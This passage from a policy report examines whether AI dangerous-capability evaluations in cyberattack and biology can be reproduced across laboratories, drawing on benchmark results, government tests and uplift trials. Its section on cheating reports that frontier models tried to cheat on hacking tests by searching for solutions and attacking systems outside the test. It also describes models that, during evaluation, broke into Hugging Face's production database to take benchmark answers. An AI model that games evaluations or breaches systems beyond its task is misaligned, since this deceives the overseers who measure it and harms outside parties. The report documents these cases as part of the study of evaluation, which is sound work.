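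Removing tools also made little difference to scores, partly because the testers removed only the agent's direct access to either Python or the command line and left both installed on the machine. The agents soon learned to run the missing tool through the other. But on InterCode, removing the Python tool multiplied token use by 13 for Model E and by 120 for Model F. With a tighter token cap, two laboratories whose tools differed in this way could have reported quite different scores.

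Model E's average score on InterCode fell by 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while the score of Model F, which ran with other settings that limit randomness, barely changed. The list of key findings swaps the two models, and AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the work, repeats the mistake.

#### Faults in the test environment

A keyword search of the InterCode records found signs of a fault in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed runs and 40% of Model F's. In one task, the agent had to download a file but could not reach its internet address. Both models failed the task all ten times, although the testers could open the file in an ordinary browser. In another task, the instructions named the file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

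The search gives only a rough count, because a run can hit a fault but fail for another reason. Seah and colleagues say the affected tasks could still be solved by other routes, which stronger models would probably have found. But a second, automated scan flagged trouble with internet access in nearly all of the roughly 40 hard tasks and in very few easy ones. Some of those tasks may have been hard because the environment was broken. Stuck agents may also be more likely to look for help online, which would produce the same pattern.

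Reproducibility checks can miss faults in the task files, such as a wrong file name, because every laboratory that installs the same files will get the same unfair failures. A fault in one laboratory's internet connection would show up as a disagreement between the laboratories' results. To find a fault that the laboratories share, someone has to read the transcripts of failed runs.

#### A finding about tokens that soon went out of date

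Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million added almost no successes, and gains had tailed off before 1 million. Model E hit the lower limit in 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but only because it kept repeating itself. Model F usually stopped well before the limit. But later, stronger models in AISI's compute study were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Seah and colleagues had warned that this might happen. The three governments' joint finding was about two fairly weak models, and it did not hold for the next generation.

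#### Marking where no software can check the answer

Software can score a hacking task by checking whether the agent found the hidden text. Singapore led the other half of the exercise, which tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information, and scoring it required judging each agent's behaviour. The testers compared the verdicts of two AI models with those of human reviewers, and the models disagreed with the humans in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. The models were more lenient than the humans in most languages but stricter in Mandarin. Free-text answers to biology questions need the same sort of judgement, so laboratories that use different AI judges could score identical transcripts differently.

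### What the members have agreed

Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published what they agreed on the following February. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points. Evaluators should state their purpose before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check transcripts for faults and report uncertainty. They should also decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.

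Three laboratories could follow all of these sensible habits and still report 73, 78 and 83 on SQuAD 2.0. The members did not agree on a token budget, a standard scaffold, or how far two results may differ before somebody has to investigate. They also left open what evaluators should share and what they should keep secret, although a laboratory cannot reproduce a test it has not seen. They did not settle whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, an explicit account of how the measured ability could lead to harm. Without one, a high score has no stated connection to the danger that a trigger is supposed to prevent.

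CAISI had published a more detailed draft two weeks earlier. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to choosing, running and reporting automated tests. The Network drew on that draft for its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, which it completed in July 2026. *Best Practice* is meant for private evaluators as well as governments and is much more specific than the February list.

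To keep results comparable, the Network says testers should always mark responses in the same way. They may vary prompts and settings between models if the aim is to find out what each can do, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its abilities. This would allow the three different prompts in the pilot, provided that all three laboratories were trying to get the model's best performance.

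The Network also advises evaluators to tune their prompts on one part of a test and take the final score from another, so that tuning does not inflate the result. As a rule of thumb, 20 to 30% of the tasks should be kept for the final score. That would be 16 to 24 of InterCode's 79 tasks, each worth 4 to 6 percentage points. Better elicitation therefore reduces statistical precision unless the test is much longer.

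The Network also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap, because the copy being tested may be degraded. A hosting company may compress the model's weights or misconfigure the software that runs it, and the damage may not show in the average score. This check is useful if the developer is acting in good faith, but a developer that wanted its model to look weak could publish low scores, which would make a faulty set-up appear to be working properly.

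The document's main limitation is that it covers only automated evaluations that already exist, such as sets of questions that software can mark. It leaves out agentic evaluations, expert assessments and human uplift studies, which testers rely on most for dangerous capabilities. It also leaves out how to interpret results. The Network says that much of its advice also applies to agents and refers readers to other guides for the rest.

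According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members will pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance documents. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, is taking comments on draft guidance about uplift evaluations until February 2027.

### Chinese models and a Network without China

China is not a member of the Network, and some arrangements that make it easier for members to reproduce results would exclude it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper by Canada's AI Safety Institute, recommends sharing dangerous test questions only with vetted recipients. It names the Network's members among the possible recipients of sensitive results. Canada could then check a British biology test, while China would have to trust the reported score.

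The American agency also has a competitive purpose. CAISI's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), which announced the February consensus, gives countering "authoritarian influence" as one of the agency's aims in the Network. The US government has since renamed the agency, and its remit in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes evaluating "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. Its measurements may be sound, but a Chinese official would have little reason to accept them unchecked.

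Anyone can check claims about an open-weight model without permission, and several Chinese companies publish their models' weights. The best-documented case is GLM-5.2, released by the Beijing company Z.ai in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the agency's results with the developer's claims. AISI tested the same model for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Both testers gauged the model's capabilities by comparing it with Anthropic's Opus models.

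| Tester | Test | Where GLM-5.2 came |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Standard coding benchmarks | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 |
| CAISI | Its own unpublished software test | Well below Opus 4.6 |
| CAISI | Several hacking benchmarks combined | Level with Opus 4.6 |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | Level with Opus 4.6 |
| AISI | Simulated attack on a company network | Level with Opus 4.5 |

The match between CAISI and AISI on hacking is the most encouraging result in the table, because the two agencies used different tasks and reached the same ranking. But a model's position relative to another model is easier to reproduce than its score. If a laboratory's set-up lowers every model's score by ten points, the ranking stays the same, but a model that would otherwise cross a fixed threshold may fall below it. The agreement also depends partly on which tests one compares, since AISI's longer test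 ranked GLM-5.2 lower than its short tasks did. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, AISI found a lag of five months on its short hacking tasks. CAISI put the model about eight months behind in overall ability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The two figures do not conflict, because overall ability is a broader measure.

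A model's score on the same test can change even when the same agency is involved. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. CAISI's July report scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9. About two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported 24% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark. The difference is more than twice that standard error, and the two agencies did not explain it. It would rarely change a verdict, but it could if a model were close to a threshold.

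For that second assessment, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published one set of results. The model scored 32% on ExploitBench. In the simulated network attack, it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Working together saves money and probably catches mistakes, but separate tests would have produced two measurements to compare.

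In at least one case, a US government laboratory has reproduced a Chinese developer's test results. CAISI downloaded the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own servers. To check that it had set the model up correctly, it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests, one of graduate-level science questions and one of competition mathematics. It also used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for its mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Neither test measures a dangerous capability, and Z.ai published no hacking results that CAISI could have checked.

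Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 above Opus 4.6 on coding, while CAISI ranked it well below. CAISI used a test it had never published, so the questions could not have been in GLM-5.2's training data, which is a good reason to prefer CAISI's result. But because the test is secret, Z.ai cannot rerun it or look for faults like the misnamed file in InterCode. Anyone can rerun a public test, but any developer can also train on it.

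Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, both publish assessments of dangerous capabilities. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 lists CAISI's own tests and Z.ai's claims as its sources, and no work by either Chinese evaluator. There seems to be no published case in which an American or British agency and a Chinese evaluator obtained, or tried to obtain, the same dangerous-capability score for the same model under the same protocol. Chinese researchers' findings on self-replication have drawn attention abroad, but that is different from a government laboratory repeating the work.

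The American role in such a comparison has become less certain. CAISI's successor has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. But NIST's website lists an item on a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, so publication may not have stopped entirely.

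The experiment would be fairly simple. Anyone can get GLM-5.2's weights, ExploitBench and CAISI's own set of 285 hacking challenges. CAISI would need to share its version of the software, its token limits and its transcripts. A laboratory in Shanghai would then need to run the tests and publish its findings, including any disagreement. No government would have to reveal a secret model or a dangerous biology question.

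## Cyberattack evaluations

Cyberattack evaluations would suit such an experiment because software can usually check whether an attack worked. But as they become more realistic, they need more human judgement and become harder for a second laboratory to repeat.

### From question sets to real software

In the simplest tests, evaluators ask a model questions. AISI describes a common version in which software marks the answers to hundreds of questions. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research organisation Epoch AI of the public evidence on one model, includes a similar test in which models turn plain-English requests into command-line instructions. Software can mark a multiple-choice answer, but a person or another model has to mark an explanation. Question sets are cheap and easy to copy. But they measure knowledge, and a model that knows how an attack works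 may still be unable to carry one out.

In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to find and submit hidden text. Software checks whether the submission matches, so scoring needs no judgement. Evaluators do use judgement when they grade the tasks by difficulty. UK AISI uses four levels, from tasks for technically minded beginners to tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. At OpenAI, an in-house expert assigns the levels. A trigger based on "expert-level" tasks would depend on these judgements, and possibly on very few tasks. Only eight of the 70 tasks that AISI used to compare open-weight and closed models were at expert level.

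A cyber range is a simulated network that the model attacks step by step. AISI's "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack that Kimi K3 faced, has about 20 machines in four connected parts. The model starts with access to one corner of the network and must take over all of it. Software records each step, so evaluators can score partial progress. Evaluators have to use judgement to work out why a model stopped, because it may lack a particular hacking skill or may have lost track of a long plan. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. One model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so its failure did not show whether it could attack industrial equipment.

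The most realistic tests use software that people actually run. In some, the model gets a description of a known flaw and must write an exploit, which is a working attack that uses the flaw. Examples are ExploitBench, the Chrome test that CAISI ran on GLM-5.2, and ExploitGym, which contains 898 flaws. In ExploitGym, a model proves that it has taken control of a program by reading a secret piece of text. Software can check this, but a second AI model has to judge whether the first used the flaw it was assigned. ExploitGym's designers told Epoch AI that probably only 60 to 70% of the flaws allow an attacker to take control this way. A perfect model would therefore score about 65%, and a model would need about three-quarters of that score to reach a trigger set at 50%.

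In other tests, the model looks for flaws that nobody knows about. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a technical report published with the model, describes VulnLMP, a test in which the model works for days on widely used programs such as browsers. OpenAI treats a crash only as a lead and wants stronger proof, checked by its own software, that an attacker could exploit it. Someone still has to judge how serious each finding is. There is also no answer key, so a model that finds nothing may be weak or may have searched sound code. A second laboratory can't easily repeat a successful test, because the software's maker will fix the flaw and often publish the fix. The laboratory could test the old version, but by then a newer model's training data may describe the flaw.

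### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from general release. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in their software. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic reported a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's later account of this work, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the model's ability to develop exploits a "step-change". Their main worry in internal tests was that it could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete one.

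Anthropic first measured this ability by having the model search for unknown flaws. The results were impressive but hard for outsiders to rerun. CyberGym, a public benchmark in which models crash programs using known flaws, allows a more direct comparison. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in Anthropic's tests and Opus 4.6 66.6%. Epoch AI later used 74% for Opus 4.6, in line with a note in the system card for Opus 4.7. If the score for Mythos Preview stands, the new figure cuts the gap from 16.5 points to about 9, although neither model had changed.

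AISI published government results the same month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not complete Cooling Tower.

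In May, AISI reported on a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview (a version saved at a particular point in training). It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. If an agreement had applied to any model that completed The Last Ones in more than half of its attempts, Claude Mythos Preview would have been below the threshold in AISI's first report and above it in the second, although both checkpoints had the same name.

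Luck may explain some of the difference. If both checkpoints truly succeeded 45% of the time, ten attempts with each would still produce a gap of three or more successes about one time in four. But the newer checkpoint also completed a range that the older one had not, and Epoch AI rates it much stronger on a broader set of tests. Epoch AI also says that Glasswing's members received the newer checkpoint on 7 April, so AISI's first results described a weaker model than the one already in use. ISO's requirement that laboratories test identical items would have to apply to the checkpoint, because one product name can cover several.

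Epoch AI's review, published in June, combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model develops exploits, so the index is good evidence of a jump in that ability. Epoch AI compiled scores that developers, AISI and others had already produced, so the index isn't an independent replication. Some of these scores are the average success rate of single attempts, while others count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in eight or sixteen attempts.

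The review was much less certain about whether Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and an older model might also have found many more flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers. These reports are compatible, since curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, which may have left little to find. To separate the model's effect from that of the spending, someone would have to run an older model on the same code with the same budget.

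Laboratories can compare models on writing exploits for known flaws, but Epoch AI could not identify any benchmark for finding flaws in source code that still separated the leading models. This uncertainty would affect a trigger that required both abilities, as OpenAI's Critical threshold does.

### GPT-5.5

More organisations evaluated GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. OpenAI's system card gives the company's own results and summarises tests by AISI, CAISI and Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers.

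| Evaluator | Test and scoring rule | GPT-5.5 | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 simulated networks, passed if any of 16 attempts works | 93% | 73% (GPT-5.4) |
| Irregular | 11 long attack scenarios, average success rate | 26% | 9% (GPT-5.4) |
| AISI | Expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, average success rate | 67% | 52% (GPT-5.4) |
| AISI | The Last Ones, complete attacks | 1 of 10 | None (GPT-5.4) |
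| CAISI | Security experts' probing of the model | Marginally better | (GPT-5.3-Codex) |

All four rated GPT-5.5 above an earlier model, but they differed on the size of the improvement. Even the 14-point gain AISI measured on expert-level tasks could be due to chance, given margins of error of 16 points for GPT-5.5 and 19 for GPT-5.4. Different scoring rules may explain much of the gap between OpenAI's 93% and Irregular's 26%. GPT-5.5 solved seven of Irregular's 11 scenarios at least once, so it would have scored 64% under a rule closer to OpenAI's. AISI's expert-level figure likewise rises from 67% to 90% if one success in five attempts is enough.

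The two published counts for The Last Ones also differ. OpenAI's system card gives one success in ten attempts, while AISI's May report gives three. Neither explains the difference. AISI may have tested a later version of the model, or a second set of runs may have produced more successes by chance, since ten attempts cannot reliably distinguish a success rate of 10% from one of 30%. UK AISI reports that a 100-million-token attempt with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85. At that price, 100 attempts would cost about $8,500 and cut the standard error on a 30% success rate from 14 percentage points to 5.

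OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High for cyber but below Critical. It relied heavily on the model's failure to produce a complete working attack on hardened software in VulnLMP, and the system card does not report anyone outside OpenAI running that test. The tests that outside groups ran were easier to score but matched the wording of the threshold less closely.

### Whether cyber is the most reproducible domain

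Cyber probably has the most reproducible tests of the three domains. Software checks whether the attack succeeded, and laboratories can copy a whole test environment exactly, which they cannot do with human volunteers or a biology bench. UK AISI and CAISI used The Last Ones in their joint test of Kimi K3. Irregular has run one set of scenarios on models from several developers and told Epoch AI that the results are comparable. On those scenarios, Mythos Preview succeeded 29% of the time and GPT-5.5 26%. Repeat runs are also fairly cheap and take far less time than a laboratory trial with volunteers. Ranking cyber first is a judgement based on these conditions, because the Network's joint exercise did not measure how much hacking scores vary between laboratories.

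However, these tests quickly become too easy for new models. Epoch AI considers Cybench and CyberGym essentially saturated by Mythos Preview, meaning that the model scores about as high as flaws in the tests allow. OpenAI did not run its capture-the-flag tasks on GPT-5.5 Pro because the standard GPT-5.5 had already saturated them. At AISI, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon, so it keeps the cap despite knowing that it understates what the models can do.

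Two laboratories will agree on the results of a saturated test because every strong model scores close to the maximum. Such a test can confirm that a model has passed an old threshold, but it can't show whether the model has passed a higher one. The Last Ones is becoming saturated too. No model had completed it before April 2026. By the time of the Kimi K3 assessment that summer, four publicly released closed models had done so, and the most capable succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts. Parties that wrote specific tests into an agreement would have to replace them within months and run the same models on the old and new versions to set an equivalent threshold.

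Scores on the ranges were also still rising at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so it is unclear which token budget to use even for the longest tests.

A more serious problem is that performance on a range may not predict performance in real attacks. AISI's ranges have no staff defending the network and no defensive software, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Irregular's results for GPT-5.5 suggest that defences matter. The model succeeded in 98% of attempts at simulated network attacks but only 54% of attempts at tasks that tested evasion. One of OpenAI's simulated networks temporarily locks out an attacker that trips too many defences, and GPT-5.5 passed it where the two earlier models had failed. AISI is building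 ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses. These should be more valid, but perhaps less reproducible if human defenders take part, since each team would respond differently.

Models may also have seen the answers to public tests in training. OpenAI's capture-the-flag tasks come from public competitions, and other benchmarks use known software vulnerabilities with public histories. Publishing records that help outsiders check a result can make this problem worse. Epoch AI used the full ExploitBench runs on Hugging Face to recalculate scores by its own rule, but developers could also train on those runs, deliberately or by accident.

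### Cheating and the July 2026 incident

Software can confirm that a model submitted the right answer, but not that the model got it by solving the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute examined sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking tests. Some searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems outside the test. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates include failed attempts and come from an automated monitor that may have missed some cases.

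AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in its published results, based on its staff's manual review of transcripts. Asking the models can't replace that review, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Automatic scores in cyber evaluations therefore still need a human check, and two laboratories may disagree about what counts as cheating. A rule against searching the internet makes the test a fairer measure of skill but less like a real attack, since a real attacker would search for help.

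The best-known case is the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on the ExploitGym benchmark, with the usual restrictions on hacking reduced to measure their full ability. The models took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database, and OpenAI concluded that they had been intensely focused on solving the benchmark.

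Discarding the affected runs would correct the ExploitGym score but also remove the strongest evidence of danger, because breaking into a real company is closer to the harm in question than anything in the benchmark. OpenAI sees the incident as confirming that the abilities AISI measures on its ranges carry over to real systems. A single case cannot show how often they do, and Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, but the incident is still better evidence about defended networks than a success on a range with no defenders.

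The parties to an agreement would therefore have to decide in advance whether a spoiled run counts as a failure, a success or neither. They would also need a rule for what a model does outside the test, since a trigger tied only to the ExploitGym score would not cover the break-in.

Evaluators' responses to such incidents may also affect reproducibility. AISI has disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests acted against real people and organisations, and it has since tightened the security of its evaluations. The Network had already found signs in its joint exercise that poor internet access made some hacking tasks harder. Two laboratories that isolate their tests to different degrees may therefore get different scores, so the protocol would have to specify the degree of isolation as well as the tools.

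### The open-weight lag

If a closed model sets off a trigger, its developer can restrict who uses it, watch for misuse and withdraw it. Those measures are much less useful once an open-weight model is equally capable, because its users can remove its safeguards and run it in private. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cyber, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model. In July, UK AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The two organisations used different tests and compared different models, so the later estimate doesn't show that the gap has started to widen.

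The lag on a single test can be shorter. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once, about three months after Mythos Preview first did. But it still trailed the most capable American models, which reached step 28.5 on average, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 also never achieved full control in any ExploitBench task, while the leading models did so in about half of them.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that this progress has overtaken the debate about restricting Mythos. But the restriction still matters if defenders use the delay to find and fix flaws, which is the purpose of Project Glasswing. They will also have to deliver the fixes faster. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, for about $1,000 per attack.

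A lag of six or seven months is long enough for governments to warn each other, protect a model's weights and repair important software. They would have more time if tests during development triggered the commitments, because the lag is counted from the closed model's release. Restrictions meant to last longer than the lag would have to cover open-weight models too. Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so an agreement that bound only American developers would lose much of its effect within a year.

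## Biological uplift evaluations

Evaluators can usually use software to check whether a simulated cyberattack worked, but they have no equivalent check for biology because asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical. Instead, they ask models questions about laboratory work, have experts grade models' advice, or compare how well people do a harmless version of the work with and without a model. The last method comes closest to measuring uplift, but its results are the hardest to reproduce.

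### How the tests produce a number

The best-known biology benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), written by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. It tests the ability to fix problems in virology experiments, and many of its questions include images. In the version that Anthropic uses, the score is the share of questions on which a model picks every true statement from a list and no false ones. Random guessing on a list of five statements would succeed once in 32 attempts. Expert virologists average 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the experts in early 2025, according to METR (2026), and Anthropic reports 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview.

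In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and grade what they receive. Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to rate Mythos Preview from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that few experts could provide. The median rating was 2. Two biology experts gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4. Under the benchmarks Anthropic had set for its two weapons thresholds, a median of 2 would be a meaningful sign that the model could help people with basic training make known weapons, and ratings of 4 from a third of the experts would suggest that it could help skilled teams develop new ones. The benchmarks link ratings to thresholds, but the ratings are the opinions of a small panel, and another panel might grade differently.

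A randomised trial assigns people by lot to work with a model or without one. If p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ the rate without it, researchers can express uplift in at least three ways:

difference = p₁ − p₀

ratio = p₁ / p₀

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

The choice of uplift measure can decide whether a trigger applies. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe novices with large language models (LLMs) as 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them. That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a difference of 12 percentage points and a ratio of about 3.4. A trigger set at "four times" would apply if it were defined by the odds ratio, but not if it were defined by the ratio of accuracies.

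### The main trials

RAND and OpenAI published the first sizeable trials in early 2024, on models that are now long out of date. Anthropic ran a trial in 2025 that contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, and another in 2026 for Mythos Preview. Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, tested people on computer-based tasks. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In all six trials, the control group had the internet but no language model. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

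| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36 novices, students and experts | Plan an attack on paper | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students | Written tasks, marked out of 10 | Accuracy up 0.88 points for PhDs and 0.25 for students, neither significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 people per group | Draft a plan for acquiring a weapon, up to two days | 63% ± 13 with Opus 4, 25% ± 13 without: ratio 2.53 |
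| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Three laboratory tasks, eight weeks | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without: ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight sets of computer tasks, up to 13 hours each | Just over 17% with models, about 5% without: odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 28 PhD-level biologists | Write a procedure for recovering a virus, 16 hours | 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18 with Mythos Preview; significantly better than control |

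The Active Site trial deserves the most weight as evidence on hands-on work. Its researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Participants, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

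Only nine people succeeded, four with models and five without. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The interval around its estimate runs from a quarter of the success rate without models to 2.6 times that rate.

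Other measures from the same trial suggest a modest benefit. Of the people with models, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gap just short of statistical significance. The model group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated ratio of 1.42 for a typical task (0.74 to 2.62), but the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. A ten-person pilot at a US national laboratory also suggested a benefit but was far too small to confirm one.

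### Why the results disagree

The two trials published in February 2026 make the most useful comparison. Both gave novices much the same mid-2025 models, but Zhang and colleagues found a large effect and Active Site found no significant effect. The trials differed mainly in the tasks they set. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with models scored 27.7% on the VCT, compared with 5.1% for novices without models and 22.2% for experts. Active Site's participants also had to handle cells and equipment in a laboratory, and both groups in that trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

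Even in computer-based tests, uplift depends on the details of the task. For one virology design task, Zhang and colleagues gave the key scientific paper to both the group with models and the group without. The group without models scored 58.2% and the group with them 53.4%, a statistically negligible difference. Models may help mainly with finding the right source, in which case a test that supplies the source will show little uplift.

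Written tests don't measure what biologists often call tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily put into words. Biologists disagree about how large a barrier to misuse it is. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, written tests are more informative about the danger than the Active Site result suggests.

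*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed Active Site's records of the DNA task and found that the models had often given bad advice at a step that required no laboratory skill. In the original coding, 56 people in the model group had requested the right pieces of DNA and only 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 21% that suggested poor hands-on skill. The laboratory notebooks showed that many people had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%. Newer models no longer give this bad advice, which is a good reason to expect more uplift in a repeat of the trial, although nobody has yet shown it with people.

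The age of the models therefore matters as much as the design. Active Site finished in August 2025 and published in February 2026, when stronger models were already on sale. Its result is evidence about mid-2025 models used by novices, but it provides little evidence about the models a government would want to test now.

Participants also differ in how well they use a model. In an uplift trial, the participant chooses what to ask, checks the answers and decides what to do next, as a scaffold does in an automated test. Many participants do these tasks badly. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, models working alone often beat novices using models. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although judging the state of a culture is partly a visual skill. But participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not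 have changed the result.

Experts can ask better questions and spot more errors, and in OpenAI's trial they gained more than students did. But several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One warned that they might have this impression because people miss errors outside their own field. Laboratory trials of skilled people would help settle whether experts or novices gain more, but all the published laboratory trials have used novices.

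Safeguards are another source of disagreement. Participants in RAND's trial used public versions of the models and ran into refusals, while Active Site and Anthropic removed safeguards. Removing them changes what a trial measures, from what people can do with the public product to what someone who stole the weights could do.

### Why a second laboratory would struggle to repeat a trial

Two laboratories can't recruit identical participants, even if they test identical copies of an open-weight model. They also can't share volunteers, because someone who has spent eight weeks learning to grow cells is no longer a novice. A second Active Site trial would need about 150 new people, and a group in Shanghai might differ from one in Boston in schooling, English and familiarity with AI. These differences would add to the gap between the laboratories' results (B in ISO's formula).

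The control group's access to AI help is also hard to hold constant. Active Site had to block chatbots, AI summaries in search results and every messaging service through which a participant could get help. Four of the 76 people in its control group still reported occasional use of AI tools. As AI-written material spreads across the web, an "internet only" group will get more help from models indirectly. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, if better search tools had raised the control group's score from 25% to 40%, the assisted group's 63% would have counted as an uplift of about 1.6 times, although the model would have been just as useful to an attacker. Anthropic tries to address this by measuring uplift against the tools available in 2023, but volunteers recruited now still use the current internet.

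When groups are small, one participant's score can move a result across a risk threshold. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times would have reached 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5%. In a group of ten, one participant scoring 25 points lower would have reduced the average by that much.

Even a single company has trouble keeping conditions the same across its trials. In Anthropic's trials of written virus-recovery procedures, people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors, compared with 5.6 for people using the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been less helpful, but the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use its 16 hours, while the Opus 4.6 group had three. With about ten people in each group, the gap could also be chance. Models can change during a trial, too. Active Site and Zhang and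 colleagues both gave participants new models as developers released them, which is realistic but means a second team could not recreate the mixture.

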